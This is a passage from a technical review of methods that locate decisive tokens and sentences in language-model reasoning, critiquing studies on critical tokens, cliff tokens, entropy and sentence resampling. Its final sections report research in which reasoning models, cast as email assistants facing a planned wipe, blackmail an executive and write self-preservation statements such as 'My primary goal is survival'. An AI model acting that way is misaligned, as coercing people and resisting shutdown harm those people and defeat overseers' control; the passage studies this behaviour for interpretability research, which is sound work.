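To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues forced the model to write a different token in place of the critical one. About 30% of continuations then reached the right answer, and for over 90% of the problems at least one of 64 continuations did. They compared these rates with zero, the rate when the critical token stays. That zero comes from the definition of a critical token, not from new rollouts, so it is probably slightly too low, but this error is far too small to explain the 30%.

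Forcing a different token also makes the improvement look larger than a plain restart would. Suppose the critical token had a probability of 60% and always led to failure, while the alternatives led to success 30% of the time. A restart that allowed the same token again would succeed in only 12% of cases (0.4 × 30%), compared with 30% when a different token is forced. Success rates from the two methods therefore can't be compared without knowing the token's probability.

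### The visible mistake may be somewhere else

In one wrong response, the critical token is "owed". No rollout that kept it reached the right answer, but many that used "paid" instead did. Neither word is a calculation error. Lin and colleagues compared each critical token with the token human annotators had marked as the error. The two differed in 65% of the GSM8K responses and 87% of the MATH responses.

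Critical tokens also varied in whether they came before or after the marked error. In GSM8K, 33 came before it and 32 after. In MATH, 56 came before and 31 after. A critical token can come before the error when it commits the model to an approach that the model will probably carry out badly, with the error appearing only later. It can come after the error when the model corrects itself in some rollouts, so the success rate doesn't reach zero until the chance of a correction has passed.

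A pivotal token can lower the model's chance of success without introducing a false statement. In one equation, Phi-4 could either multiply both sides by the denominators separately or cross-multiply directly. Both methods are valid, but the model reached the right answer more reliably by cross-multiplying. In a physics question, the preferred token after "Given" is "the" and the rejected one is "that", though a person checking the text for errors would have no reason to flag either word.

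### A threshold that allows for noise

A fixed threshold of 0.2 takes no account of how uncertain the estimates are. Ko, Kang and Lee (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, instead use a threshold that depends on the sampling noise. With $p_t$ as the estimated success probability after token $t$, from 64 rollouts, a *cliff token* is one for which

$$p_{t-1}-p_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_{t-1}(1-p_{t-1})+p_t(1-p_t)}{64}}$$

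The square root is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard errors in one direction 5% of the time. The test therefore checks whether the data rule out, at the 5% level, a true drop of 0.1 or less. To pass, the estimated drop has to be at least about 0.18 when one of the two success rates is close to 0 or 1, and about 0.24 when they lie on either side of 0.5.

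Ko and colleagues applied the test to every token of 1,610 responses from seven small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The responses covered 230 problems from the mathematics benchmarks GSM1K, MATH500 and the much harder AIME 2025. The work took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs. The compute needed for a full scan grows with the square of the response's length, because a longer response needs both more rollouts and longer ones. Scanning a 1,000-token response requires generating about 32 million tokens.

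They found 709 cliffs in 358 responses. As with the questions for Phi-4, a cliff can occur only if the model first has some chance of succeeding. Llama-3.2-1B gave 30 wrong answers on AIME with no cliffs, because its success probability never reached 5%.

Wrong responses contained more cliffs than correct ones for six of the seven models. Some of this difference should appear even if single tokens play no special role. The success probability has to fall from its starting value to 0 in a wrong response but end at 1 in a correct one, so wrong responses should contain more large drops.

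### Deleting the token or keeping it

The more informative experiment samples new rollouts from two prefixes of each response, one that stops just before the first cliff token and one that includes it. The model may still write the same token when it continues from the shorter prefix.

Deleting the first cliff token from Llama-3.1-8B's wrong responses on GSM1K raised the share of successful rollouts from 23% to 60%, a difference of 37 percentage points (95% interval 23 to 50, 21 responses). On MATH500, the share rose from 27% to 54% (27 responses). These rollouts were not used to choose the tokens, so they are good evidence that many of the first cliffs in this model's wrong answers are genuine drops in the success rate.

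The cliff token makes much less difference in other models. Qwen3-4B on GSM1K succeeded in 38% of rollouts without the cliff token and 36% with it, though there were only four responses to test. Wrong responses contained cliffs in 19 combinations of model and benchmark. In ten of these, the average gap between the two success rates was below 0.18, the smallest drop that could have qualified as a cliff in the original rollouts. Part of a large estimated drop is often due to chance, so new rollouts tend to show a smaller one.

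Ko and colleagues place more weight on another figure, the share of responses for which at least one of 64 rollouts succeeds. When they deleted the token, this share was 100% in every combination. That result mostly follows from how they chose the positions, because a cliff can occur only where the estimated success rate is already at least 0.18, and with a true rate of 0.18 the chance that all 64 rollouts fail is about three in a million. When they kept the token, the share ranged from 67% to 100%, so most responses could still recover after a cliff.

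They also compared cliffs with critical tokens on the same wrong responses. Restarting before the first cliff gave a higher success rate than restarting before the critical token in 18 of 19 comparable settings. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the rates were 43% and 12%. (The 43% is lower than the earlier 60% because wrong responses without a cliff count as zero here.) A higher rate before cliffs is expected, because the success rate must be high enough there to drop sharply, while a critical token often comes after most of the drop. The size of the gap is still useful to know, because a researcher who intervenes just before a critical token may be working on a response that would fail nearly nine times out of ten even if that token were resampled.

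A cliff is also a poor predictor of the final answer. Of the 358 responses with at least one cliff, 116 (32.4%) still ended correctly. This is expected if a token lowers the chance of success from 90% to 65%, because most continuations still succeed. The share that ended correctly was 23% for Llama-3.2-1B and 52% for Qwen3-8B. Ko and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at correcting themselves. Another possible reason is that many of the cliffs identified in Qwen3-8B's responses are not real drops in the chance of success.

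### Cliffs at tokens with no alternative

Ko and colleagues divide cliffs into three types. At a *sampled-off cliff*, the model wrote a token other than its most probable one. At an *uncertain cliff*, it wrote the most probable token but also gave others substantial probability. At a *deterministic cliff*, the token it wrote had a probability above 99%.

Sampled-off cliffs, where the sampled token was not the most probable one, fit well with the idea that chance matters at forks. Sampled-off tokens make up only 3% to 5% of all tokens but 18% to 61% of cliffs, depending on the model. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the token at 17 of these cliffs with the most probable one raised the success rate in 15 cases. In GPT-3.5, by contrast, Bigelow and colleagues found that change points were hardly related to token probability.

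Deterministic cliffs make up between 9% and 48% of the total, depending on the model. They shouldn't exist, because the $1-q$ bound limits the drop in success probability at such a token to less than one percentage point, while a cliff requires an estimated drop of at least 18 points.

According to the appendices, Ko and colleagues used identical sampling settings for the original responses and the rollouts, so a difference in settings cannot explain the conflict. The settings make the conflict worse, because they include top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit, here between 80% and 95%, and discards the rest. A token with a probability above 99% reaches the limit alone, so every rollout that started just before it had to begin with that token. The true drop at a deterministic cliff is therefore exactly zero.

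The obvious explanation is noise. The following arithmetic is not from the paper. If the success probability is constant at 0.5, the difference between two estimates from 64 rollouts each has a standard error of 8.8 percentage points. The threshold is then about 24 points, or 2.7 standard errors. The difference exceeds it by chance about 0.3% of the time, which produces a false cliff at roughly one token in 300. At a constant success probability of 0.9, the false-cliff rate is about a tenth as high. The usual 5% error rate of such a test is higher because it applies to tokens with a true drop of exactly 0.1.

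An error rate of 0.3%, though low for one comparison, is a serious problem for a scan of thousands. Qwen3-8B had 46 deterministic cliffs in 230 responses. At this error rate, about 15,000 near-certain tokens at a success rate around 0.5 would produce 46 false alarms. That is an average of 65 such tokens per response, which is easy to reach with length limits between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens.

Noise should produce false cliffs at other tokens too. If it does so at the same rate as at near-certain tokens, the total number of false cliffs can be estimated from the cliffs at near-certain tokens. In Qwen3-8B, near-certain tokens make up 69.1% of all tokens and account for 47.9% of cliffs, so an estimated 69% of all cliffs are false (47.9 / 69.1).

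| Model | Cliffs found | Near-certain tokens among cliffs | Near-certain tokens overall | Estimated share of false cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 47.9% | 69.1% | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 44.4% | 73.9% | 60% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 124 | 29.8% | 64.3% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 21.6% | 66.8% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 15.1% | 73.5% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 111 | 8.9% | 74.3% | 12% |
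| Gemma-3-4B | 84 | 45.2% | 77.6% | 58% |

The first four columns come from Ko and colleagues, and the last is the new estimate. Across all seven models, the estimate implies that about 290 of the 709 cliffs, or four in ten, are false. This figure is rough because the two kinds of token may not be spread equally across high, middling and low success rates.

The new rollouts from the delete-or-keep test independently support the table. Averaged over all responses with a cliff, both correct and wrong, keeping the first cliff token lowers the success rate by about 26 points in Llama-3.1-8B but only 8 points in Qwen3-8B. An average of 8 is about what one would expect if most of Qwen3-8B's cliffs are false, and it is hard to explain if every cliff is a real drop of about 18 points.

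Ko and colleagues explain deterministic cliffs differently. They gave the prefix before each one to another Qwen model and checked which token it favoured. Qwen3-0.6B favoured the same token at 44 of the 46 positions from the much larger Qwen3-8B, and in the other direction the models agreed at all 37 positions. Ko and colleagues see this as a sign of a "shared family-level bias" towards particular mistakes. But two related models will agree on almost any token to which one of them gives a 99% probability, such as the second half of a common word or the digit after "2 + 2 =". The results would support a shared bias only if the models agreed more often at deterministic cliffs than at other near-certain tokens, and agreement rates of 95% to 100% leave little room for that.

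Their conclusion that larger models fail with more confidence has the same weakness. The deterministic share of cliffs rises from 30% in Qwen3-0.6B to 48% in Qwen3-8B. If a larger model has fewer real cliffs, false ones make up a larger share of the total, even if the way it makes mistakes stays the same. This would also raise the share of responses that end correctly after a "cliff".

A software fault may still have caused some of these drops, for instance if the program tokenized the prefix differently when it restarted a response. New rollouts only at the deterministic cliffs would settle this, because any drops that remained would be due to a fault rather than noise.

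### Testing fewer positions

Searching in larger steps may miss fewer real drops in success rate than Ko and colleagues' figures imply, because noise may also explain many of the misses. They compared success rates only at the ends of short chunks, with the same threshold as the full scan. Chunks of 4 tokens caught 40.7% of the cliffs from the full scan, and chunks of 32 caught 34.5%. They attribute the misses to success rates that fall and recover within a chunk, the same cancellation that affects pivotal token search. But if recoveries were the main cause, one would expect chunks eight times as long to miss many more cliffs. The small difference suggests that most of the missing cliffs vanish when one uses slightly different estimates, as false cliffs would.

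Raising the base threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the number of cliffs from 709 to 202. At a success rate of 0.5, it cuts the false-alarm rate from one token in 300 to about one in 14,000. Ko and colleagues decided against the higher threshold because it left too little data, and it also discards real drops of moderate size. Retesting only the flagged positions with new rollouts would keep more of those drops and use a small fraction of the compute that the original scan needed.

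The $1-q$ bound reduces the number of rollouts needed without losing accuracy. The model outputs the probability of each token as it writes, so a researcher can rule out every token with a probability above 82% as a cause of an 18-point drop before sampling any rollouts. In these seven models, 64% to 78% of tokens had a probability above 99%. The success rate barely changes across an unbroken run of such tokens, so one set of rollouts can be used for the whole run.

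*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) also describes a search that combines a first step that takes little compute with rollouts. It selects positions where the model spreads its probability widely, substitutes other tokens there, and generates continuations to see whether the result changes. The rollouts are necessary because the probability can be spread over words that lead to the same result. In one example, the candidates include "company" and "company's", and the choice between them has no real effect on the reasoning.

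## Entropy and other cheap substitutes for resampling

Even an efficient search needs hundreds of rollouts for one response. A model computes a probability for every possible next token anyway, so researchers often use these probabilities to guess where a response could have gone differently. The usual measure is entropy, which is higher the more widely the model spreads its probability:

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

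Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at position $t$. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, 0.69 if two tokens share it equally and 2.30 if ten do. Entropy depends on the position, so the same word can have a high entropy in one sentence and almost none in another.

### Two positions with the same entropy

In the earlier example about whether 91 is prime, the model gave "7" a probability of 60% and "5" 40% after "Dividing by". The entropy there is 0.67. Suppose the model also chose between "so" (60%) and "hence" (40%) in the sentence before. The entropy is again 0.67, but 65% of rollouts end in "no" whichever word the model writes. In contrast, 95% of rollouts end in "no" after "7" and 20% do after "5".

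A quantity called mutual information separates the two cases:

$$I = H(\text{token}) - H(\text{token} \mid \text{outcome})$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the token that remains once we know how the response ended. Knowing the ending doesn't help us guess between "so" and "hence", so all 0.67 remains and $I$ is zero. For "7" and "5", about 0.35 remains and $I$ is 0.33. $I$ is also the average amount by which writing the token reduces the uncertainty about the outcome.

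The last term can't be negative, so $I$, the average information that a token provides about the outcome, is at most the entropy at its position. $I$ can be zero even when the entropy is high. A large expected shift therefore requires some uncertainty about the next token, but that uncertainty isn't sufficient to produce one.

Low entropy is more informative than high entropy. If the entropy is below 0.01, the top token has a probability above 99.8%, and by the $1-q$ bound, choosing it can't change the probability of any outcome by more than 0.2 percentage points. A different token could still change the outcome greatly, but the model would choose one less than once in 500 tries.

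Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, build the distinction into a formal definition of a fork. They require that the outcome leaves at most a small uncertainty $\epsilon$ about the token, and that the token leaves at most a small uncertainty $\delta$ about the outcome. It follows that

$$H(\text{token}) - \epsilon \le H(\text{outcome}) \le H(\text{token}) + \delta$$

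At such a position, token entropy is a good estimate of how varied the outcomes are. A choice between "so" and "hence" doesn't qualify, because knowing the outcome tells you little about which word the model chose. The bound is useful only once someone has shown that the position is a fork, which entropy alone can't do.

Their work concerns diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and can fill in its positions in any order. In one example, a program could import either numpy or statistics. If the model fills in the function body first, that settles which library to import, so the entropy at the import line has dropped sharply by the time the model reaches it. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it has to write the import line while both libraries are still possible. Results about entropy in diffusion models therefore don't carry over directly to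 ordinary ones.

### How "forking token" came to mean "high-entropy token"

Bigelow and colleagues defined forking tokens by their effect on the outcome. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, used the same name for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. They generated more than a million tokens with the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and the top 20% began at 0.672, just below the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two words.

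The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often introduce a new step. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas. This fits the idea that high-entropy tokens direct the reasoning, but a list of tokens can't show whether choosing a different one would have changed the answer.

Wang, Yu and colleagues also tried using one sampling temperature at positions above the entropy threshold and another everywhere else. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at high-entropy positions gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could make the model write nonsense. They take this to confirm that the high-entropy tokens act as forks.

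Both results would be likely even if no single token had much influence. Lowering the temperature can't do much where one token already has 99.9% of the probability, but raising it there does a lot of damage. If the top token has 99% and a hundred unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1%, the entropy is only 0.10. Doubling the temperature then cuts the top token to about 50%, so the model would write an unsuitable token about half the time. The experiment shows that randomness does less harm where several continuations are plausible. Because it changed thousands of positions at once and measured only the final accuracy, it can't show which positions affected the answer.

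There are also far too many high-entropy tokens for most of them to be forks. A response of 1,000 tokens has about 200 in the top 20% by entropy. The limit on total movement derived earlier means that a sampled response can contain, on average, at most about six jumps of 20 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. So at most about 3% of those 200 tokens can produce such a jump, and in a response of 10,000 tokens, at most about 0.3% of the top 20% can.

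Later papers on training often use this wider meaning, calling any position above an entropy threshold a fork or a decision point. A loose definition may be good enough for training. Wang, Yu and colleagues got equal or better results when they trained on only the top 20% of tokens by entropy, and including many unimportant positions in that set does little damage. But a researcher who picks one high-entropy position for an intervention will usually pick one that hardly affects the answer.

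### Planning phrases

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether high-entropy tokens are the ones used to plan a solution. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Typical examples are "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". They counted every token in such a phrase as a planning token.

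Most planning tokens were among the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the others reflect variation in phrasing or calculation that leaves the reasoning unchanged.

That is plausible, but the 10% figure is low partly because planning phrases are rare. If fewer than 10% of the top 30% of tokens by entropy are planning tokens, then high-entropy planning tokens make up less than 3% of the text. More than half of all planning tokens have high entropy, so planning tokens make up less than 6% of the text. Even if all of them had high entropy, they would make up less than a fifth of the high-entropy tokens.

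A stricter entropy cut-off gives a higher share of planning words. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, used simple lists of words and symbols to sort tokens into planning and execution, and left out tokens that matched neither. Planning words such as "therefore", "suppose" and "wait" made up 1.9% of the sorted tokens overall and 15.8% of those in the top 1% by entropy. That is about eight times the overall share, but most of the highest-entropy tokens are still not planning words.

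Neither comparison involved rollouts, so the two studies measure how well one substitute agrees with another, but not how well either finds the tokens that change the outcome. A planning phrase isn't necessarily a fork, since a model may write "let's try a different approach" and still reach the same answer. In the example about 91, the digit "7" decides the answer, but both definitions would count it as execution.

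### Checking high-entropy positions with rollouts

The search in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* does use rollouts. It takes the five highest-entropy positions in a response, tries the three most probable alternative tokens at each, and samples ten rollouts per alternative, for 150 in total. A position counts as a fork if more than half of the rollouts from at least one alternative end in a different answer from the original response.

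The task was to decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact. In one response, the forks included a choice between "2024" and "2023" as the year of a figure, and a later choice between "different" and "consistent" in the verdict. These choices are much closer to forks in the original sense than a list of connecting words is.

However, the lack of rollouts that keep the original token weakens the procedure. Suppose that at some position the response is equally likely to end in "yes" or "no", whichever token comes next. Each alternative then has a 38% chance that at least six of its ten rollouts disagree with the original answer. With three alternatives, the position passes the test 76% of the time, even if the tokens are synonyms. Ten more rollouts with the original token would show that the answer was just as uncertain without the change.

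The procedure also can't find a fork outside the five highest-entropy positions. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* doesn't report how many of those five usually failed, so it is unclear how often a high-entropy position is harmless.

### Rewording the question

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, look for tokens that depend on how the question is worded. They generate a response by greedy decoding, then put a paraphrase of the question, with all the numbers and relationships unchanged, in front of the same response and recompute the model's probabilities at each position. They mark a position as a candidate if the model's top choice there is now a different token.

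This takes one pass over the existing text for each paraphrase, with no new responses to generate. To pick one token from the candidates, they score each by

$$\Delta = \max_i p_i - p_{\text{original}}$$

where both probabilities come from the model's predictions after the paraphrase. A high score means that the model now clearly prefers another token. In a problem about a card game, a wrong response subtracts the points a player lost from her final score. The method picked out "subtracting", and replacing it with "winning" led to the correct answer.

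Shi and colleagues tested their candidates on 100 wrong responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems. They drew 40% of the candidates from the early reasoning steps, repeated this ten times and did the same with randomly selected tokens. Rollouts that started after a candidate were more likely to have a success rate near zero than rollouts that started after a random token. Success rates mostly stayed low for the next five to ten tokens. Replacing candidates with other tokens raised accuracy by much more than replacing random tokens.

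A success rate near zero after a token doesn't show that the token caused the failure, since success may already have been unlikely before it. The replacement test is more convincing, but random tokens are a weak baseline. Ko and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the tokens written by Llama-3.1-8B had a probability above 99%. Replacing a token at those positions can hardly help, because there is no sensible alternative.

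Candidates are rarely of this kind, because a paraphrase most easily changes the model's top choice where two tokens were already close in probability. So they should have higher entropy than random tokens, which could by itself explain some of their advantage. A comparison with random tokens of equal entropy would show whether the paraphrases add anything. The score $\Delta$ may well add something, because it is low when two synonyms merely swap places with similar probabilities. But the experiment sampled from all the candidates, so it doesn't test the final step of choosing among them by score.

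### Comparing two models

Another option is to compare the model with a stronger one. Shen and colleagues generated responses with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, and calculated how a much larger reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, would have continued at each token. Their usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy

$$s_t = -\sum_i p_i^{\text{base}} \ln p_i^{\text{reasoning}}$$

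which is high when the small model favours tokens that the large one considers unlikely. Most of the disagreement was concentrated in about 8% of the tokens. The strongest disagreements came early, most often around 5% of the way through the response, and usually where the small model's entropy was also high.

The overlap with entropy is partly built into the formula, because cross-entropy equals the base model's entropy plus a term for the difference between the models. If both models gave "so" 60% and "hence" 40%, they would agree perfectly, but $s_t$ would still be 0.67, which is above the 0.47 threshold that Shen and colleagues calibrated in one case on GSM8K problems. Some of the early disagreement may also be stylistic, because reasoning models tend to open with phrases such as "Okay, let's try to figure out".

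To test whether these positions matter, they let the large model write one token wherever the disagreement spiked, then returned control to the small model. They measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with eight responses per problem.

| Where the large model writes | Share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 0% | 13.0% |
| at random positions | 15% | 20.1% |
| at the start of the response | 15% | 20.9% |
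| where cross-entropy spikes | 13% | 52.4% |
| where the difference term alone spikes | 8% | 55.4% |
| where the small model's entropy spikes | 8% | 65.8% |
| everywhere | 100% | 78.1% |

The choice of position clearly matters here, though random positions are again an easy baseline to beat, because at most of them both models would write the same token and the large model's turn changes nothing. The entropy result is the most surprising. Shen and colleagues present entropy as a variant that needs less compute, since it doesn't use the large model to decide where to intervene, but it also gave the highest accuracy of any rule that used 8% or 13% of the tokens.

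*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It compared three original models with four trained versions, since one model had been trained in two ways. With greedy decoding, the trained version preferred a different token from the original at only 1% to 4% of positions. The original model's entropy was 8 to 13 times as high at these positions as elsewhere. The token the trained version preferred there was nearly always among the original model's top five, and on average it ranked about second.

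They then replaced the original model's token at each of these positions with the trained version's choice, and the accuracy matched the trained version exactly. They see this as causal evidence that a few tokens explain the whole improvement. But using the trained version's token wherever the two differ reproduces the trained version's response, so the accuracy could hardly have been different. Their control, which inserted random tokens at the same positions, did no better than the original model. This shows that the replacement has to be a good one, but it is little evidence about the positions.

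Akgül and colleagues generated text with the original model but used the trained version's token wherever the original's entropy exceeded 1.2, without checking whether the two models disagreed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained version's accuracy for one pair of models, came close for another and gave substantial gains for the other two. In at least some models, therefore, most of the places where the trained version's choices mattered were places where the original model had high entropy.

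These experiments measure how much outside help improves a response, not where the response was decided. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model may supply a word that the small model would almost never have written, in which case the position wasn't a fork for it. The problem is smaller for Akgül and colleagues, whose replacements were mostly the original model's second-ranked token. Both teams also changed many tokens in the same response, so the gain can't be traced to any single token.

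### What each signal can locate

| Signal | What it can be trusted to find | Check against rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | positions where the next token is uncertain; very low values rule out a large shift from the top token | *Reasoning Pattern Matters* tests the top five positions per response, without rollouts that keep the original token |
| Planning phrases | places where the text announces a step or a change of approach | none |
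| Paraphrased questions | tokens that depend on the wording of the question, often in responses that are already failing | Shi and colleagues compared them with random tokens in 100 wrong answers by one model |
| Disagreement with a stronger model | positions where the stronger model's token is likely to help | none for single positions; only accuracy after many replacements |

Entropy is the most useful of these as a first step, because it takes almost no compute and reliably excludes most of the text. The remaining positions still need rollouts, both with the original token and with its alternatives. Probes that estimate the outcome distribution from activations might reduce the compute needed, and some methods already use entropy to choose where to steer, but both depend on how many high-entropy positions are real forks, which is not yet known. For *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues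 collected rollouts at every token of a chat model's responses to 100 questions. Comparing these rollouts with the model's entropy at each token would give a first estimate.

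## Resampling sentences instead of tokens

Changing a single token can have little effect even when the idea it belongs to determines the answer. Suppose "5" replaces "7" after "Dividing by" in the example about 91. A model that reasons at length might find a remainder, then try 7 in the next sentence and still answer "no". The answer depends on dividing by 7, but a test at that token would barely show it. A decision can also build up over a passage in which each sentence shifts the probability of the outcome by only a few percentage points.

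Both problems are worse in reasoning models, which write out a long *chain of thought* before they answer and often go back to correct earlier steps. The chains that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues analysed in *Thought Anchors* (2025) average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. Restarting only between sentences therefore saves a lot of compute. A sentence also tends to make one claim or propose one step, so researchers can ask what would have happened if the model had written a sentence with a different meaning.

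### Measuring the effect of a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on ten problems from the MATH benchmark that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect response. At each sentence, they compared 100 rollouts that start just before the sentence, so the model writes something else in its place, with 100 that start just after it.

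The new sentence often means the same as the old one. To filter out such cases, a second model converts each sentence into a vector, and the researchers keep a rollout only if the cosine similarity between the old and new sentences is below 0.8. Let $P(a)$ be the share of the remaining rollouts that end in answer $a$, and $Q(a)$ the share when the original sentence stays. The *counterfactual importance* of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

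$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Suppose there are only two outcomes, right and wrong. If 50% of rollouts are right with a different sentence and 90% with the original, the importance is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

The score would be zero if both rates were the same. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt.

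The filter matters most for sentences that the model would nearly always write in some form. Suppose 80% of the new sentences mean the same as the original and also lead to success 90% of the time, while the other 20% lead to success 50% of the time. Without the filter, the success rate before the sentence is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, and the importance falls from 0.51 to 0.03. Apart from sampling noise, the unfiltered measure can only underestimate the contrast with a different sentence, because near-copies make the two distributions more similar. Bogdan and colleagues suggest instead that it may overestimate the importance of such sentences.

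One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the correct answer is 19. The success rate declines until sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, and then rises sharply. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences the model wrote there instead. One also proposes converting to decimal, and its rollout succeeded. Another starts converting the digits directly to binary, and its rollout failed. Of these two, only the second is a real alternative to the original plan.

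### Plans and doubts score higher than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o label each sentence by its function. Among the common types, sentences that state a plan and those that express uncertainty or reconsider an earlier step had the highest average importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although a third of all sentences were calculations. The same pattern held for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The planning phrases in the previous section were not checked against rollouts in this way, but these results support the idea that planning often matters, at least at the level of sentences.

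An older measure, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, instead ranks calculations as having the largest effect. A plan may not change the immediate answer at all, because the model hasn't carried it out yet. For this reason, the decision to convert to decimal had little effect on forced answers, though it largely determined the calculations that followed.

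Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the high scores for plans and expressions of uncertainty. Two small samples from the same distribution will usually differ, and any difference raises the KL divergence, so sentences with few replacements that differ in meaning should score too high. But plans and expressions of uncertainty had more of these replacements than calculations did, so noise should have raised the scores for calculations more. The evidence is still limited to ten problems, and the average score for a sentence type doesn't identify the decisive sentence in a particular response.

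### When the content comes back

Removing a sentence at one position doesn't stop the model from writing the same thing later. In *Thought Branches* (ICLR 2026), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how often this happens. They resample from the target sentence and look for the closest match to it anywhere in the new text. If the match is close enough, they cut the text there and resample again. They repeat this until the content no longer returns or they reach a set limit. The number of rounds the content survives is its *resilience*.

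They then define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses the same KL divergence but keeps only rollouts in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembles the original. It thus compares responses that contain the original sentence with responses in which that sentence's content never appears.

Macar and colleagues adapted their main scenario from a test by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive plans to wipe the assistant at 5 pm and is having an affair. Macar and colleagues took 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence.

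Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change of two to four percentage points for two outcomes near even odds. Inserting such sentences also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues suggest, though not definitively, that the models wrote them to rationalise a decision that had other causes.

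Removing a sentence doesn't remove the motive it expresses. The prompt still describes the planned wipe and includes an instruction to consider how the situation affects the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. A model could act to preserve itself without writing that motive down. The result is good evidence that these sentences have little effect on the outcome, but weaker evidence about why the models blackmail.

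Sentences that set out a plan had higher counterfactual++ importance, partly because of how the measure is defined. If the original sentence proposes threatening the executive by email, a response that carries out the threat will probably contain a similar sentence somewhere. Keeping only rollouts without a similar sentence therefore tends to exclude blackmail, even if the original sentence had no influence on whether the model blackmails.

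Sampling noise may add to the difference, because if content keeps returning, few rollouts lack it. For two outcomes near even odds, comparing 10 such rollouts with 100 others gives an expected KL divergence of about 0.055 even if the true rates are identical. With 90 instead of 10, the figure is about 0.011. Unless the researchers corrected for this, resilient content should score higher from noise alone. The reported values for self-preservation are below even the smaller figure, which could happen if the estimates pool many rollouts or if nearly all rollouts ended the same way. In the second case, the outcome was already so certain that no ordinary sentence could have changed it much.

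### Edits the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues also tested whether an edit works better when it is *on-policy*, meaning text that the model could plausibly have written at that point. They sampled many possible next sentences from the model and selected one with the desired meaning, such as doubt about the plan or concern about its ethics. An *off-policy* edit is text that the model probably wouldn't have written there. For these, they tried sentences written by hand, by other models, and by the same model in a different context.

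They inserted these sentences at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each response, in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. Most of the off-policy edits barely changed the rate of either behaviour. The on-policy edits had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour.

The immediate reactions differ less. Macar and colleagues compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it, and also ran the test on mathematics problems. Each table cell shows the share of insertions with no local effect, then the share after which the model changed its plan.

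| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| written by hand | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| same model, different context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| sampled at that position | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, off-policy edits changed the plan almost as often as on-policy ones, so the models can't have ignored them. They may have returned to the old plan later, or changed it in a way that didn't prevent blackmail. In one example, after a handwritten sentence of doubt about the approach, the model stops thinking about the executive's passcode and considers exposing his affair to colleagues so that someone removes him. This counts as a change of plan, though not the one the sentence was meant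 to encourage.

On-policy edits also tend to fit the context better. The sampled "However, that's speculative" responds to a far-fetched idea in the preceding sentence, while a generic "But I'm not sure" may have nothing to refer to. Typing the same words by hand at the same position would have the same effect, so the advantage must come from the wording and how well it fits the context. When Macar and colleagues resampled the model, its sentences were more effective than even those written by an AI agent that could see the token probabilities.

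In mathematics, on-policy edits failed to have a local effect more often than any other kind of edit, so their advantage doesn't hold in every domain. In the blackmail scenario, the advantage held even at randomly selected positions. That control was meant to compare types of edit, so it doesn't show how much editing at important positions adds.

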